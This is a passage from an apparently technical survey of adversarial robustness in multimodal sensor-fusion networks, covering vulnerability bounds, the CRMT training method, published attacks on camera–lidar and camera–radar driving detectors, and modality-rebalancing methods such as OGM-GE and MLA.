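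d ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁).

For an attack on both inputs, the denominator becomes √[(c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²], and d measures the combined change. The same derivation works for three or more inputs.

Yang, Wei and colleagues call the product c × τ the *vulnerability indicator*. The lead is the same whichever input the attacker chooses, so the input with the largest indicator has the lowest bound.

The integration factor c alone isn't a reliable measure of reliance because it depends on the scale of the modality's features. If an encoder's features doubled in size and the classifier's weights on them halved, the network would make the same predictions, but c would halve while ζ and τ doubled. The modality's contribution to the lead, c × ζ, wouldn't change, and neither would c × τ. Comparing c between modalities makes sense only if their features are on similar scales.

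### Three worked cases

In the following cases the bias is zero. Each pair of numbers gives the value for the first modality and then the second.

| Case | c | τ | ζ | Lead | c × τ | Bound, first attacked | Bound, second attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 6.5 | 6, 1 | 1.08 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1.5 | 7.0 | 4, 2 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 0.5, 5 | 2, 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5, 5 | 4.33 | 1.3 |

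In case 1, the first modality contributes 6 points of the 6.5-point lead and is also the more fragile, so it is the weak point. Without it, the network would still answer correctly with a lead of 0.5, but an attack can make its contribution negative.

Case 2 has more equal weights and a better-trained second encoder, which together raise the bound on the first modality from 1.08 to 1.75. Either change alone would raise it only to 1.25. The combined effect is larger because moving weight to the second modality raises the bound more when that modality's margin is larger. However, the bound on the second modality falls from 6.5 to 3.5.

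Case 3 has the same weights and margins as case 1, so each modality contributes as much to the lead as it did there. Only the fragilities differ, but the weak point is now the modality that the network uses less. The better target depends on the product of reliance and fragility, so neither alone is enough to identify it.

Yang, Wei and colleagues report a milder effect on Food101, a dataset of food photographs with accompanying text. Removing the text reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 5.0%, while removing the photograph reduced it only to 78.3%, so text was the dominant modality. Attacking the photograph reduced accuracy to 72.8%, which is lower than with no photograph at all. They didn't attack the text with gradient methods, which need continuous data, so the experiment doesn't show which input was more vulnerable to attack.

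### What the second sensor adds

With zero bias, the bound for attacking the first modality can also be written as

ζ₁/τ₁ + c₂ζ₂ / (c₁τ₁).

The term ζ₁/τ₁ is the bound the first modality would have if it classified alone, and the other term is the protection the second modality adds. In case 1 the two terms are 1 and 0.08, so the network is barely harder to attack than one with a single sensor. In case 2 the second term is 0.75.

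Modality imbalance makes a fusion network more vulnerable by weakening the backup that the second sensor provides. If the second sensor's encoder is undertrained, ζ₂ is small, and if the network relies more on the first sensor, c₂ is small relative to c₁. A network that relies too heavily on the first sensor is then about as easy to attack through it as a network with no other sensor.

Adding a sensor can also make a network more vulnerable to attack. In case 3, the first modality alone would have a bound of 4. Adding the second sensor gives an attacker a new target with a bound of only 1.3.

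If both margins are positive and the attacker can choose either input, the lower of the two bounds is highest when c₁τ₁ = c₂τ₂. Each weight is then inversely proportional to the modality's fragility. The bound equals the sum of the two modalities' separate bounds, which is 1.5 with the margins in case 1, 2.5 with those in case 2 and 4.1 with those in case 3. The inverse-variance rule sets weights by average error, so it would give a large weight to a sensor that is very accurate but easy to fool, whereas weighting by fragility would give that sensor a small one. Equal weights aren't the safest choice in general, just as Kim and Ghosh found for random noise in their linear model.

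Larger margins help only if fragility doesn't grow as fast. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to networks that take a weighted average of complete predictions, and concludes that larger unimodal margins give greater robustness. That holds for a fixed τ, but multiplying one modality's scores by ten multiplies both its margin and its τ by ten, so its separate bound doesn't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on τ, points out that a standard network may have a much larger margin than these networks and still lose it after a far smaller change to the input.

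### Training for a higher bound

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) is Yang, Wei and colleagues' method for raising the bound. In an ordinary classifier, the weights W determine both c and ζ, so improving one can worsen the other. CRMT separates them by requiring the class vectors within each modality to be perpendicular and have length 1, and by giving every class an adjustable weight, a, for each modality. Training then has two steps.

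The first step trains the whole network on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on small margins. Here a margin is the difference between a modality's own scores for the correct class and a rival, before multiplication by a. With two classes and margins m₁ and m₂, the penalty for one example is

log(e^−m₁ + e^−m₂).

Suppose the first modality has a margin of 4 and the second has a margin of 0. The penalty's derivative is −0.982 with respect to the second margin and −0.018 with respect to the first. Under the shared error alone, both derivatives would be about −0.018, as in the earlier camera–lidar example. The penalty therefore gives the second modality's encoder a much stronger training signal than the shared error alone would.

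The second step freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the weights a to maximise the average lower bound over the training examples. This step can move weight away from a fragile modality but can't make that modality's encoder less fragile.

Yang, Wei and colleagues tested CRMT on Kinetics-Sounds, on UCF101 (101 human actions, with colour images and optical flow) and on VGGSound (309 kinds of event, with images and sound). They compared it with Gradient-Blending, which gives each encoder its own loss, and with adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data. Accuracy in per cent, on clean data and under a PGD attack on both inputs, was:

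| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Attacked | UCF101, clean | Attacked | VGGSound, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient-Blending | 70.4 | 34.4 | 78.4 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 50.7 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 50.9 | 40.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 46.8 | 78.9 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 12.4 |
| CRMT + adversarial training | 76.2 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 41.4 |

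CRMT improved clean accuracy on all three datasets. Compared with ordinary joint training, it raised robustness by 20.0 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only 6.8 on VGGSound and 0.2 on UCF101. Adding it to adversarial training raised robustness by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds but by only about half a point on each of the other two datasets, where adversarial training provided most of the protection.

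Balancing modalities does not reliably protect a fusion network from attack. On UCF101, the balancing method Gradient-Blending raised clean accuracy by 4.2 points but cut accuracy under attack by more than half. On VGGSound, it withstood attacks better than one method designed for robustness, a result Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute to larger unimodal margins. If its margins also grew on UCF101, the network's sensitivity to perturbations must have increased enough to outweigh that gain.

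In an ablation on UCF101, the perpendicular class vectors alone didn't improve robustness, but each training step did. The second step alone only marginally reduced the imbalance in the vulnerability indicators, perhaps because its effect is limited when one encoder is poorly trained.

### Equal reliance, unequal fragility

The single-input tests on Kinetics-Sounds help separate the two properties. Accuracy in per cent was:

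| Training | Images missing | Sound missing | Images attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 48.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial training | 48.2 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 36.9 |
| CRMT | 56.0 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |
| CRMT + adversarial training | 54.7 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 46.4 |

After CRMT, the network did slightly better without sound than without images, so it no longer relied mainly on sound. Attacking the sound still reduced accuracy much more, to 32.7%, compared with 68.2% for an attack of the same size on the images. The remaining gap must come largely from fragility rather than reliance. *SAGG* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found a difference in the same direction in a similar network on this dataset, with estimated Lipschitz constants of 8.74 for the sound encoder and 6.31 for the image encoder.

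Adversarial training barely changed how much the network relied on sound, but it raised accuracy under a sound attack from 11.0% to 36.9%. This was a larger gain than CRMT achieved by equalising reliance, and combining the two methods worked best. These results are consistent with vulnerability being the product of reliance and encoder fragility, with each method mainly reducing one of the two, although CRMT may also have changed the encoders' fragility.

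The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work in which defending one input with adversarial training reduced robustness to attacks on the others. Testing only the defended input would miss this.

### Limits of the bound

A lower bound guarantees that smaller changes can't alter the answer, but a larger change won't necessarily alter it either. The Lipschitz constant describes the steepest possible response, and an attacker may find no direction in which the network responds that strongly.

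Engineers often bound the Lipschitz constant of a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds such bounds extremely loose for standard deep networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), tighter estimates for the region around each input gave an average guaranteed radius 6.14 times as large as the simple bound did, with no change to the networks.

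Loose estimates can make the wrong input look like the weak point. Suppose the bound of 1.08 in case 1 is ten times too low, while the bound of 6.5 is exact. The first input then withstands changes of up to 10.8, so the second, at 6.5, is the easier target.

Some estimates of robustness can be too high. Zhang and Zhang measured how steeply each encoder responded by applying a numerical method to its local derivatives. This method can miss a steeper response between the measured points, so their average robustness radius of 0.073 for ordinary joint training is an estimate rather than a guarantee. A guarantee would also have to cover every rival class, because an attack can sometimes reach another class more easily than the one with the second-highest score.

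Bounds for different modalities aren't directly comparable, because pixel values and metres share no common scale. Measuring lidar positions in centimetres instead of metres makes every change 100 times larger numerically and τ 100 times smaller, so the bound rises from 1.08 to 108 although the attack is no harder. The bound can compare two networks that take the same inputs, but ranking a camera against a lidar also requires a judgement about how much an attacker can change each sensor's data.

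Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, limit each attack on a modality to a fraction of the size of its features. They measure the modality's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. This product doesn't depend on units. Concentrating a fixed total attack budget on the more vulnerable modalities made attacks stronger, reducing the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained humour-detection network from 41.2% to 35.8%. But a 10% change in features may be much easier to cause through a camera than through a microphone.

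Wang, Fu and colleagues avoid a common scale by giving each modality a separate limit, such as the number of altered pixels in a colour image and in a depth image. This suits an attacker who can change a few elements by any amount, but it doesn't establish how many colour pixels are as hard to alter as one depth reading.

The theory covers classifiers with a linear final layer, and its basic form assumes that each encoder receives only its own sensor's data. Yang, Wei and colleagues extend it to encoders that exchange information. An attack on the first input can then also reduce the second modality's margin, so the first input's indicator gains a term, c₂τ₂₁, where τ₂₁ is the sensitivity of the second margin to the first input. If τ₂₁ were 1 in case 2, the first input's indicator would rise from 4 to 6 and its bound would fall from 1.75 to 1.17. Sharing features early may help both encoders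 learn, as the linear theory of training suggests, but it also lets an attack on one sensor affect the other's branch.

CRMT's benefits were smaller in networks of this kind. Under a PGD attack, CRMT raised accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds only from 32.1% to 33.6% in a network with a module that links the encoders midway, and accuracy on VGGSound from 32.6% to 34.0% in a transformer trained from scratch. A pretrained transformer gained more on Kinetics-Sounds, from 8.7% to 20.8%.

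Gong and colleagues apply their bound to networks whose gates set new weights for each input, but the derivation uses the same weights before and after the attack. An attacker who can make a corrupted sensor look reliable may increase its weight as well as change its evidence, so the theory needs a further extension to cover these networks. Camera–lidar detectors fit the theory even less well because they combine features in several nonlinear layers and predict the positions of many objects at once, so their weak points have to be found by attacking them.

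## What attacks on driving detectors show

Lidar alone finds objects far better than a camera alone, but several teams have shown that a camera–lidar detector that relies mainly on lidar can still miss a car when someone alters the camera image. The camera–radar detectors that researchers have tested rely mainly on the camera, and blurred images harm them much more than false or missing radar points do.

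Most of the camera–lidar results come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's design and weights. These results indicate what such an attacker could achieve, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a car whose software is secret.

### A detector that follows lidar

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked AVOD, an open-source detector that processes the camera image and a bird's-eye map of the lidar points in two similar branches. To find out which sensor AVOD relied on, they took 600 samples from KITTI and paired every image with every lidar scan, so nearly all of the 360,000 pairs combined an image of one street with a scan of another. AVOD still drew 91% of the boxes that were correct for the lidar scan, and only 19% of the boxes it reported matched no labelled object.

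Park and colleagues then left the lidar data clean and changed the image pixels in 3,000 samples where AVOD had detected 10,920 vehicles. The changes hid 94% of the vehicles and 97% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists in those samples.

The two results are compatible because a swap and an attack test different properties. A swap uses an ordinary image of another street, which contains little evidence that a particular spot is empty, whereas an attack searches for the pixel changes that produce the strongest such evidence. The two-score detector used earlier to separate reliance from fragility fails in the same way.

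Making AVOD report a vehicle that wasn't there was harder than hiding a real one. Image changes produced a false vehicle in 89% of attempts, but the median distortion per pixel was over 1.3, compared with about 0.28 for hiding a vehicle. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to AVOD's preference for lidar. An attacker only has to cancel evidence to hide a car, but inventing one requires the image to supply evidence that lidar lacks. Reliance on lidar therefore gives some protection against this kind of camera attack.

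The distortion figures are more informative than the success rates because the attack searched for the smallest change that worked, with no fixed size limit, which makes a high success rate easier to reach. In a more demanding test, a single pattern, resized to fit each vehicle, hid 64% of vehicles from the detector. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none, so covering part of the vehicle doesn't by itself explain the failures.

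### Defences for AVOD

Park and colleagues retrained AVOD in four ways and repeated both attacks. The attacks' success rates on vehicles, in per cent, were:

| Training or design | Hiding a vehicle | Inventing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 89 |
| Training images with fog, snow and other distortions | 92 | 85 |
| Kim and Ghosh's loss for noise in a single input | 87 | 81 |
| The same loss with Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer | 80 | 39 |
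| Adversarial training | 63 | 51 |

Training on bad weather barely helped, probably because fog doesn't resemble a perturbation computed to fool the network. Kim and Ghosh's methods, which address random noise in one input, reduced the success rate of hiding attacks only to 80%. Adversarial training worked best against hiding, but nearly two-thirds of those attacks still succeeded. Adversarial training and both of Kim and Ghosh's methods also lowered AVOD's accuracy on clean data.

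Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer more than halved the success of attacks that invent vehicles but did little against attacks that hide real ones. With any fusion rule, preventing one kind of attack conflicts with preventing the other. If the rule reports an object only when both sensors support it, an attacker can't easily invent an object through a single sensor but can hide a real one by removing that sensor's support. If support from either sensor is enough, an attacker can easily invent an object but will find it hard to hide one.

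### A study in which fusion was more robust

Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, reached a more favourable conclusion about fusion. Also using KITTI, they tested whether a network could tell whether a car was in its lane within 20 metres. Their image attack altered only a sticker-sized area on the car, and their lidar attack shifted points without adding or removing any. They built early-fusion networks, which add lidar depth to the image as an extra channel, and late-fusion networks, which combine features from the image and lidar encoders.

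Late-fusion networks withstood image attacks better than image-only networks did. Early-fusion networks did no better than image-only networks, and some did worse. Shifting lidar points easily fooled a lidar-only classifier but almost never fooled a fusion network.

The fusion detectors, built from the YOLOv3 image detector, had these average precisions for cars, in per cent:

| Condition | Late fusion | Early fusion |
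|---|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 60.3 | 60.7 |
| Lidar attacked | 60.3 | 60.5 |
| Lidar missing | 34.5 | 60.6 |
| Image attacked | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Image missing | 5.5 | 0.0 |

The camera dominated in both designs. The early-fusion detector hardly used lidar, so attacking lidar could do little harm. The late-fusion detector lost nearly half its precision without lidar but none when an attacker shifted the lidar points. It therefore relied on lidar to some extent, but its lidar branch was robust to attack.

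Late fusion was more robust than early fusion, but the image attack still hid the car ahead in 75% of cases, compared with 92% for early fusion. Average precision fell to nearly zero in both. Park and colleagues didn't compare AVOD with a camera-only detector, so their 94% doesn't contradict the finding that fusion can be harder to attack than a camera alone.

The studies disagree about which sensor dominates. Park and colleagues attribute this to design. They say that Wang and colleagues merely joined existing components, and that AVOD had a higher baseline score, 71.9 against 60.3. But a higher score doesn't by itself explain why the dominant sensor would switch from camera to lidar.

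A later version of the study by Wang and colleagues also tested AVOD and found its lidar input even more vulnerable than its image input. The study attributes this to AVOD's use of a bird's-eye lidar map, which preserves the shift of every point. The YOLO-based detectors receive lidar as a depth image, and the projection and interpolation that produce it partly smooth out the shifts. The same sensor can therefore be robust in one detector and fragile in another, depending on how its data is formatted.

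Training against attacks on one of AVOD's inputs made that input slightly more robust and the other less robust. Training against attacks on both made the image input much more robust. Wang and colleagues also trained their classifiers with one sensor's features randomly set to zero, to prepare them for a broken sensor, and reported that this made them more vulnerable to attack. But the image attack's success rate rose in only one of the four classifiers, from 45% to 62%, and fell in the other three, in one case from 39% to 22%.

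### Camera patches against six detectors

AVOD is an early design that covers only the area ahead of the vehicle. Cheng and colleagues tested six newer camera–lidar detectors on nuScenes, whose data come from six cameras around the vehicle and a lidar on the roof. One is the BEVFusion described earlier, which they call BEVFusion-MIT to distinguish it from another BEVFusion, which they call BEVFusion-PKU.

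Cheng and colleagues base their conclusion that the camera matters less partly on published accuracy figures. Where camera-only versions of the detectors existed, they reached an mAP of 22.7% to 36.2%, while lidar-only versions came close to the full detectors. They also randomised a share of either the image pixels or the lidar points' positions, and accuracy fell much further when the lidar data was noisy. Neither comparison measures reliance directly, but both suggest that lidar is dominant.

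Cheng and colleagues then attacked only the camera, using printed-style patches that they projected into the images. One set of patches covered about a ninth of the rear of a car that the vehicle was following. Another lay on the road in front of a stationary vehicle. The results were:

| Detector | mAP with lidar alone (%) | mAP with both sensors (%) | Patched car's score, before and after | mAP with a road patch (%), before and after |
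|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 68.9 | 0.66, 0.07 | 75.8, 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.66, 0.11 | 80.7, 80.8 |
| UVTR | 60.9 | 65.4 | 0.89, 0.19 | 85.0, 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | – | – | 0.73, 0.18 | 72.4, 71.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 57.6 | 66.4 | 0.71, 0.22 | 88.6, 55.3 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 64.9 | 67.9 | 0.71, 0.17 | 82.4, 35.3 |

The road-patch figures come from one driving clip and seven object classes, so they aren't comparable with the mAP columns on the left.

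A patch on the car lowered its average score across all six detectors from 0.728 to 0.156. The score was below 0.3 in every detector, the threshold Cheng and colleagues used to count a detection. The average mAP for other objects in the scene barely changed, from 95.4% to 95.5%.

The accuracy a detector gained from a camera didn't predict how vulnerable the camera made it. Adding a camera raised DeepInteraction's mAP by only 0.7 points, yet the patch cut the car's score by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT gained 8.8 points, the most of the five detectors with figures, but the patch cut its score for the car the least, by 69%. Five detectors and one clip are too little evidence for an inverse relationship, but they do count against treating a sensor as safe because it adds little accuracy.

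On average, lidar gave slight protection. The same attack cut the car's score by 90% in BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, and by an average of 79% in the fusion detectors. In TransFusion, one of the fusion detectors, the cut was 89%.

### Object-sensitive and globally sensitive detectors

The road patch cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 57% and BEVFusion-MIT's by 38%, but barely changed the mAP of the other four detectors. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision fell from 99.0% to 24.2% for pedestrians and from 45.3% to 13.6% for cars, although the patch did not touch any pedestrians or cars.

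Cheng and colleagues had predicted this grouping from maps of where each detector's image input was vulnerable. They call a detector *object-sensitive* if the vulnerable areas lie mostly on the objects, and *globally sensitive* if they extend over the whole scene, including road and walls. The cut-off between the two is an average sensitivity three times as high on objects as on the background. An attacker needs access to the target to hide it from an object-sensitive detector, but can hide many objects from a globally sensitive one with a single patch on the ground.

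The difference probably comes from the camera encoder. Both BEVFusion detectors use a Swin Transformer, whose attention layers combine information from distant parts of the image. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use ResNet, a convolutional network whose small filters respond mostly to nearby pixels. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet encoder, its vulnerable areas became more concentrated on objects. They report no road-patch attack on the retrained model, so it is likely but not proven that the change protects against one.

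BEVFusion-PKU and TransFusion have similar accuracy with lidar alone and gain about the same from their cameras (3.0 and 3.4 points), but a patch on the road severely degrades one and doesn't affect the other. Reliance on lidar doesn't explain this difference in fragility.

Small tests outside the dataset gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues photographed three people on a closed road with a printed patch in front of them. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with these photographs and kept the dataset's lidar data. The patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. In a driving simulator, a road patch reduced average precision for pedestrians from 45.7% to 18.4%.

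The patches had a limited range, and their effect depended on how much of the image they filled. A larger road patch lost almost all of its effect at 10 metres, and a half-metre patch on a car barely lowered the car's score at 15 metres. Cheng and colleagues made each main patch using one half of a single clip and tested it on the other half, and they didn't attack a moving autonomous car. The study also didn't attack the design used by the open driving systems Apollo and Autoware, which combine complete predictions from separate detectors.

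### Reliance and attack success in the same detector

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, paired current data from one sensor with slightly old data from the other. This tests reliance on the delayed sensor more cleanly than a patch does, because the old frame is real data with nothing designed to fool an encoder. The damage therefore mostly reflects how closely the output follows that sensor.

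In tests on two camera–lidar detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. Late lidar data shift the predicted boxes towards where the cars were a moment earlier, and a strict scoring rule counts a displaced box as an error, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the detectors missed that many cars. The shift is still evidence of reliance on lidar, because the boxes moved with the lidar data even though the camera showed the cars' current positions.

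Shahriar and colleagues found the opposite dependence in a network that tracks objects from frame to frame. Delaying its camera images by three frames reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. The dominant sensor can therefore differ between tasks in the same vehicle. In simulations with Autoware, delays led to collisions and to braking for obstacles that weren't there.

Results for TransFusion show especially clearly that a detector can rely little on a sensor and still be fragile when that sensor is attacked. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) froze a growing share of one sensor's frames. TransFusion coped well with frozen camera frames but lost accuracy faster than other fusion detectors when the lidar froze, so it evidently depends little on fresh camera data. Yet among the six detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked, the patched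 car's score fell most in TransFusion.

The closest comparison of the two sensors in one detector comes from Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*. They inserted a computer-generated traffic cone into nuScenes scenes and changed its colours and surface shape so that detectors would miss it, making a separate version for each detector. No part of the surface moved more than 10 centimetres. They then presented the altered cone to the camera alone, to lidar alone, or to both. The average score for a cone within a metre of the correct position was:

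| Sensor that received the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Altering the camera input reduced DeepInteraction's score by 91%, and altering the lidar input reduced it by 33%, even though having a camera adds less than one point to the model's mAP. BEVFusion gains nearly nine points of mAP from having a camera, but altering the camera input reduced its score by 16%, compared with 46% for lidar.

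Two detectors with the same sensors and task can therefore have different weak points, as one would expect from the vulnerability indicator (the product of reliance and fragility). But Cui and colleagues didn't measure reliance and fragility separately. Colour and shape changes also have no common scale, so the ratio between the camera and lidar effects depends on the limits they chose for each kind of change.

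How much a detector relies on its camera may also depend on the object. In Cao and colleagues' map of detections, the camera alone was far more likely to find a traffic cone than a truck, so average mAP could understate the camera's role in detecting cones.

A detector's vulnerability to camera attacks also varies with the object and the form of attack. BEVFusion's score for the cone fell by only 16% when Cui and colleagues altered the camera view, whereas Cheng and colleagues' patch cut its score for a car by 69%. Cheng and colleagues made their patch for one car in one clip, while each altered cone had to work at many positions in scenes outside the set used to make it.

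### Camera–radar detectors

In camera–radar networks, the camera is the dominant sensor and is easy for an attacker to reach. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such networks on nuScenes in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to every point in an image.

Zhou and colleagues applied eight changes to the images: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. They changed the radar data by removing points, adding false ones or making the measured distances wrong. They altered only one sensor's data at a time.

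The table gives the clean result followed by the result under the strongest setting. Detector results are mAP in per cent, where lower is worse, and distance estimator results are mean absolute errors, where higher is worse.

| Network | Gaussian blur | 70% of radar points missing | 50% extra false points | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 36.3, 27.2 | 38.0, 37.0 | 38.0, 37.2 | 38.0, 36.5 |
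| CRN | 47.3, 35.3 | 57.5, 55.9 | 57.5, 53.7 | 57.5, 53.0 |
| RC-PDA | 0.83, 1.91 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.88, 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave | 2.04, 10.53 | 2.04, 2.09 | 2.04, 2.07 | 2.04, 2.31 |
| DORN | 2.38, 4.68 | 2.26, 2.31 | 2.26, 2.29 | 2.26, 2.64 |

Zhou and colleagues list two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the one with the lower clean error.

Blur reduced mAP by about 25% in both detectors, RADIANT and CRN, while no radar change reduced it by more than 8%. Blur also made distance errors two to five times as large, whereas the worst radar change increased them by 13% to 21%. Even the weakest vertical motion blur cut mAP by 20% for RADIANT and 14% for CRN.

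Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how the networks use radar. Camera images are dense and radar returns are sparse, so the networks rely mostly on image features and use radar to supplement them with evidence about distance. The detectors generally propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give uncertain points less weight. They are therefore likely to discard a false radar point in an empty part of the scene before it can affect the result. The distance estimators use radar measurements more directly, so wrong radar distances hurt them more.

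The missing-point test, a rough measure of reliance, supports this account. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered mAP by 1.0 point for RADIANT and 1.6 points for CRN. Detectors that lose so little when most of a sensor's data disappears aren't relying much on that sensor. Their stability under radar attack therefore suggests that radar has little influence, but doesn't establish that the radar branch is hard to fool.

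### How far the camera–radar comparison holds

The image changes affected only the front camera, one of six, which probably explains why mAP stopped falling as the blur increased. At their strongest settings, six of the seven kinds of blur reduced RADIANT's mAP to about 27% and CRN's to 35% to 36%. By then the front camera was presumably almost useless, and more blur couldn't affect the other five. The detectors' 25% loss therefore probably understates the damage from blurring every camera.

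None of the changes to the camera or radar data was optimised against the networks. Blur and lens distortion resemble the effects of dirt, vibration or interference, and a white-box attacker could probably do more damage with a less visible change. Randomly added radar points rarely match an object that the camera has proposed, but an attacker might get false points past the filter by placing them to match one. The experiments don't test this, so they can't rule out that the radar branch is fragile.

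The clean baselines also differ between the camera and radar tests. CRN starts at 47.3% in the camera tests and 57.5% in the radar tests. This 10.2-point gap is larger than the effect of any radar change. RADIANT's baselines differ by 1.7 points. Comparing final scores across the two sets would therefore exaggerate the camera's importance. The useful measure is the change from each test's own baseline.

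Small changes in the radar results may also be due to chance. Adding 10% false radar points raised both detectors' scores, by 0.6 and 0.7 points. There is also no common scale for comparing the width of a camera blur with the percentage of radar points missing. The results support the conclusion that these networks depend heavily on their cameras, but not a specific ratio, such as cameras being five times as vulnerable as radar.

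### Which versions of the single-point claim survive

Attacks on driving detectors show that altering one sensor can make a fusion detector miss individual objects. With the lidar data left clean, changes to the camera input hid most vehicles from AVOD and pushed a chosen car's score below the detection threshold in all six detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested. The evidence for whole scenes is narrower, because a road patch hid many objects from only two of the six, and both still detected some.

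The idea that the dominant sensor is the single point of failure fits some networks but not all. It fits the camera–radar networks and Wang and colleagues' detectors, where the camera dominates and image changes do the most harm. It also fits the lidar delays. But a security test that covered only the dominant sensor would miss weaknesses in AVOD and DeepInteraction. AVOD relies mainly on lidar, but an attacker can hide vehicles through its camera. The camera is also DeepInteraction's weak point for traffic cones, even though it adds almost nothing to the detector's accuracy.

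A second sensor gives partial protection against attack. In AVOD, clean lidar made it harder for an attacker to make the detector report vehicles that weren't there, and late fusion withstood image attacks better than image-only detection did. The amount of protection depends on the fusion design and on whether the attacker wants to hide an object or create one.

If modality imbalance makes detectors vulnerable, correcting it should make the same detector harder to attack. This remains untested, because none of these experiments compares two copies of a camera–lidar or camera–radar detector that differ only in how well joint training developed the weaker encoder. Wang and colleagues came closest by randomly removing one sensor's features during training. This should discourage dependence on a single input, but its effect on image attacks varied between classifiers.

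## Rebalancing the training

Rebalancing is any change to training meant to make a network learn more from its neglected modalities. *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) sorts most methods into two groups, those that adjust how fast each encoder learns and those that decouple the modalities' training. In comparisons on audio–visual datasets, decoupling has improved neglected encoders much more.

### Damping the faster encoder

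On-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM), the method of Peng and colleagues, slows whichever encoder is ahead, so that the shared error lasts longer and the other encoder can learn from it. At each training step, OGM splits the final classifier's scores into an audio part and a visual part and converts each part into class probabilities. It then compares the probabilities that the two parts give to the correct classes in the current batch of examples:

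ρ_a = Σ s_a / Σ s_v,

where s_a and s_v are the audio and visual probabilities for the correct class. The visual ratio, ρ_v, is 1/ρ_a. OGM multiplies the gradient of the encoder whose ratio exceeds 1 by

k = 1 − tanh(αρ),

and leaves the other encoder's gradient alone. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the damping.

Suppose the average probabilities are 0.6 for audio and 0.3 for images, and α is 0.5. Then ρ_a is 2 and k is 0.24, so the audio encoder takes steps about a quarter of their normal size. The damping starts abruptly, since with the same α, a ratio barely above 1 gives a k of 0.54, which roughly halves the leading encoder's steps.

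Smaller steps also reduce the random variation that comes from training on small batches, and Peng and colleagues argue that this variation helps a network generalise. They therefore add random noise to the gradients, a step they call generalization enhancement (GE). On CREMA-D, the dataset of acted emotions, accuracy rose from 51.7% with ordinary joint training to 59.0% with OGM and 61.9% with the full method, OGM-GE. On VGGSound, the full method raised accuracy from 49.1% to 50.6%. Adding the noise without slowing the leading encoder achieved most of these gains, reaching 60.2% on CREMA-D and 50.3% on VGGSound.

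The gain also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, OGM-GE gained 4.9 points on CREMA-D instead of 10.2. Vo and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own method and attributed it to this rescaling, which largely cancels changes in gradient size.

### Training one modality at a time

MLA, the method introduced in *Multimodal Representation Learning by Alternating Unimodal Adaptation* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), avoids the shared error by training on one modality at a time, for example audio in one step and images in the next. Each step updates that modality's encoder and a classifier that all the modalities share. Because the error depends only on the current modality's prediction, a good audio encoder can't remove the image encoder's training signal.

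Training the shared classifier on images might erase what it learned from audio. MLA therefore removes from each classifier update the part that would most disturb the classifier's response to the previous modality's average features. At test time, MLA makes a separate prediction from each modality and gives more weight to the more certain one. The weight is proportional to e^−H, where H is the prediction's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. For example, entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

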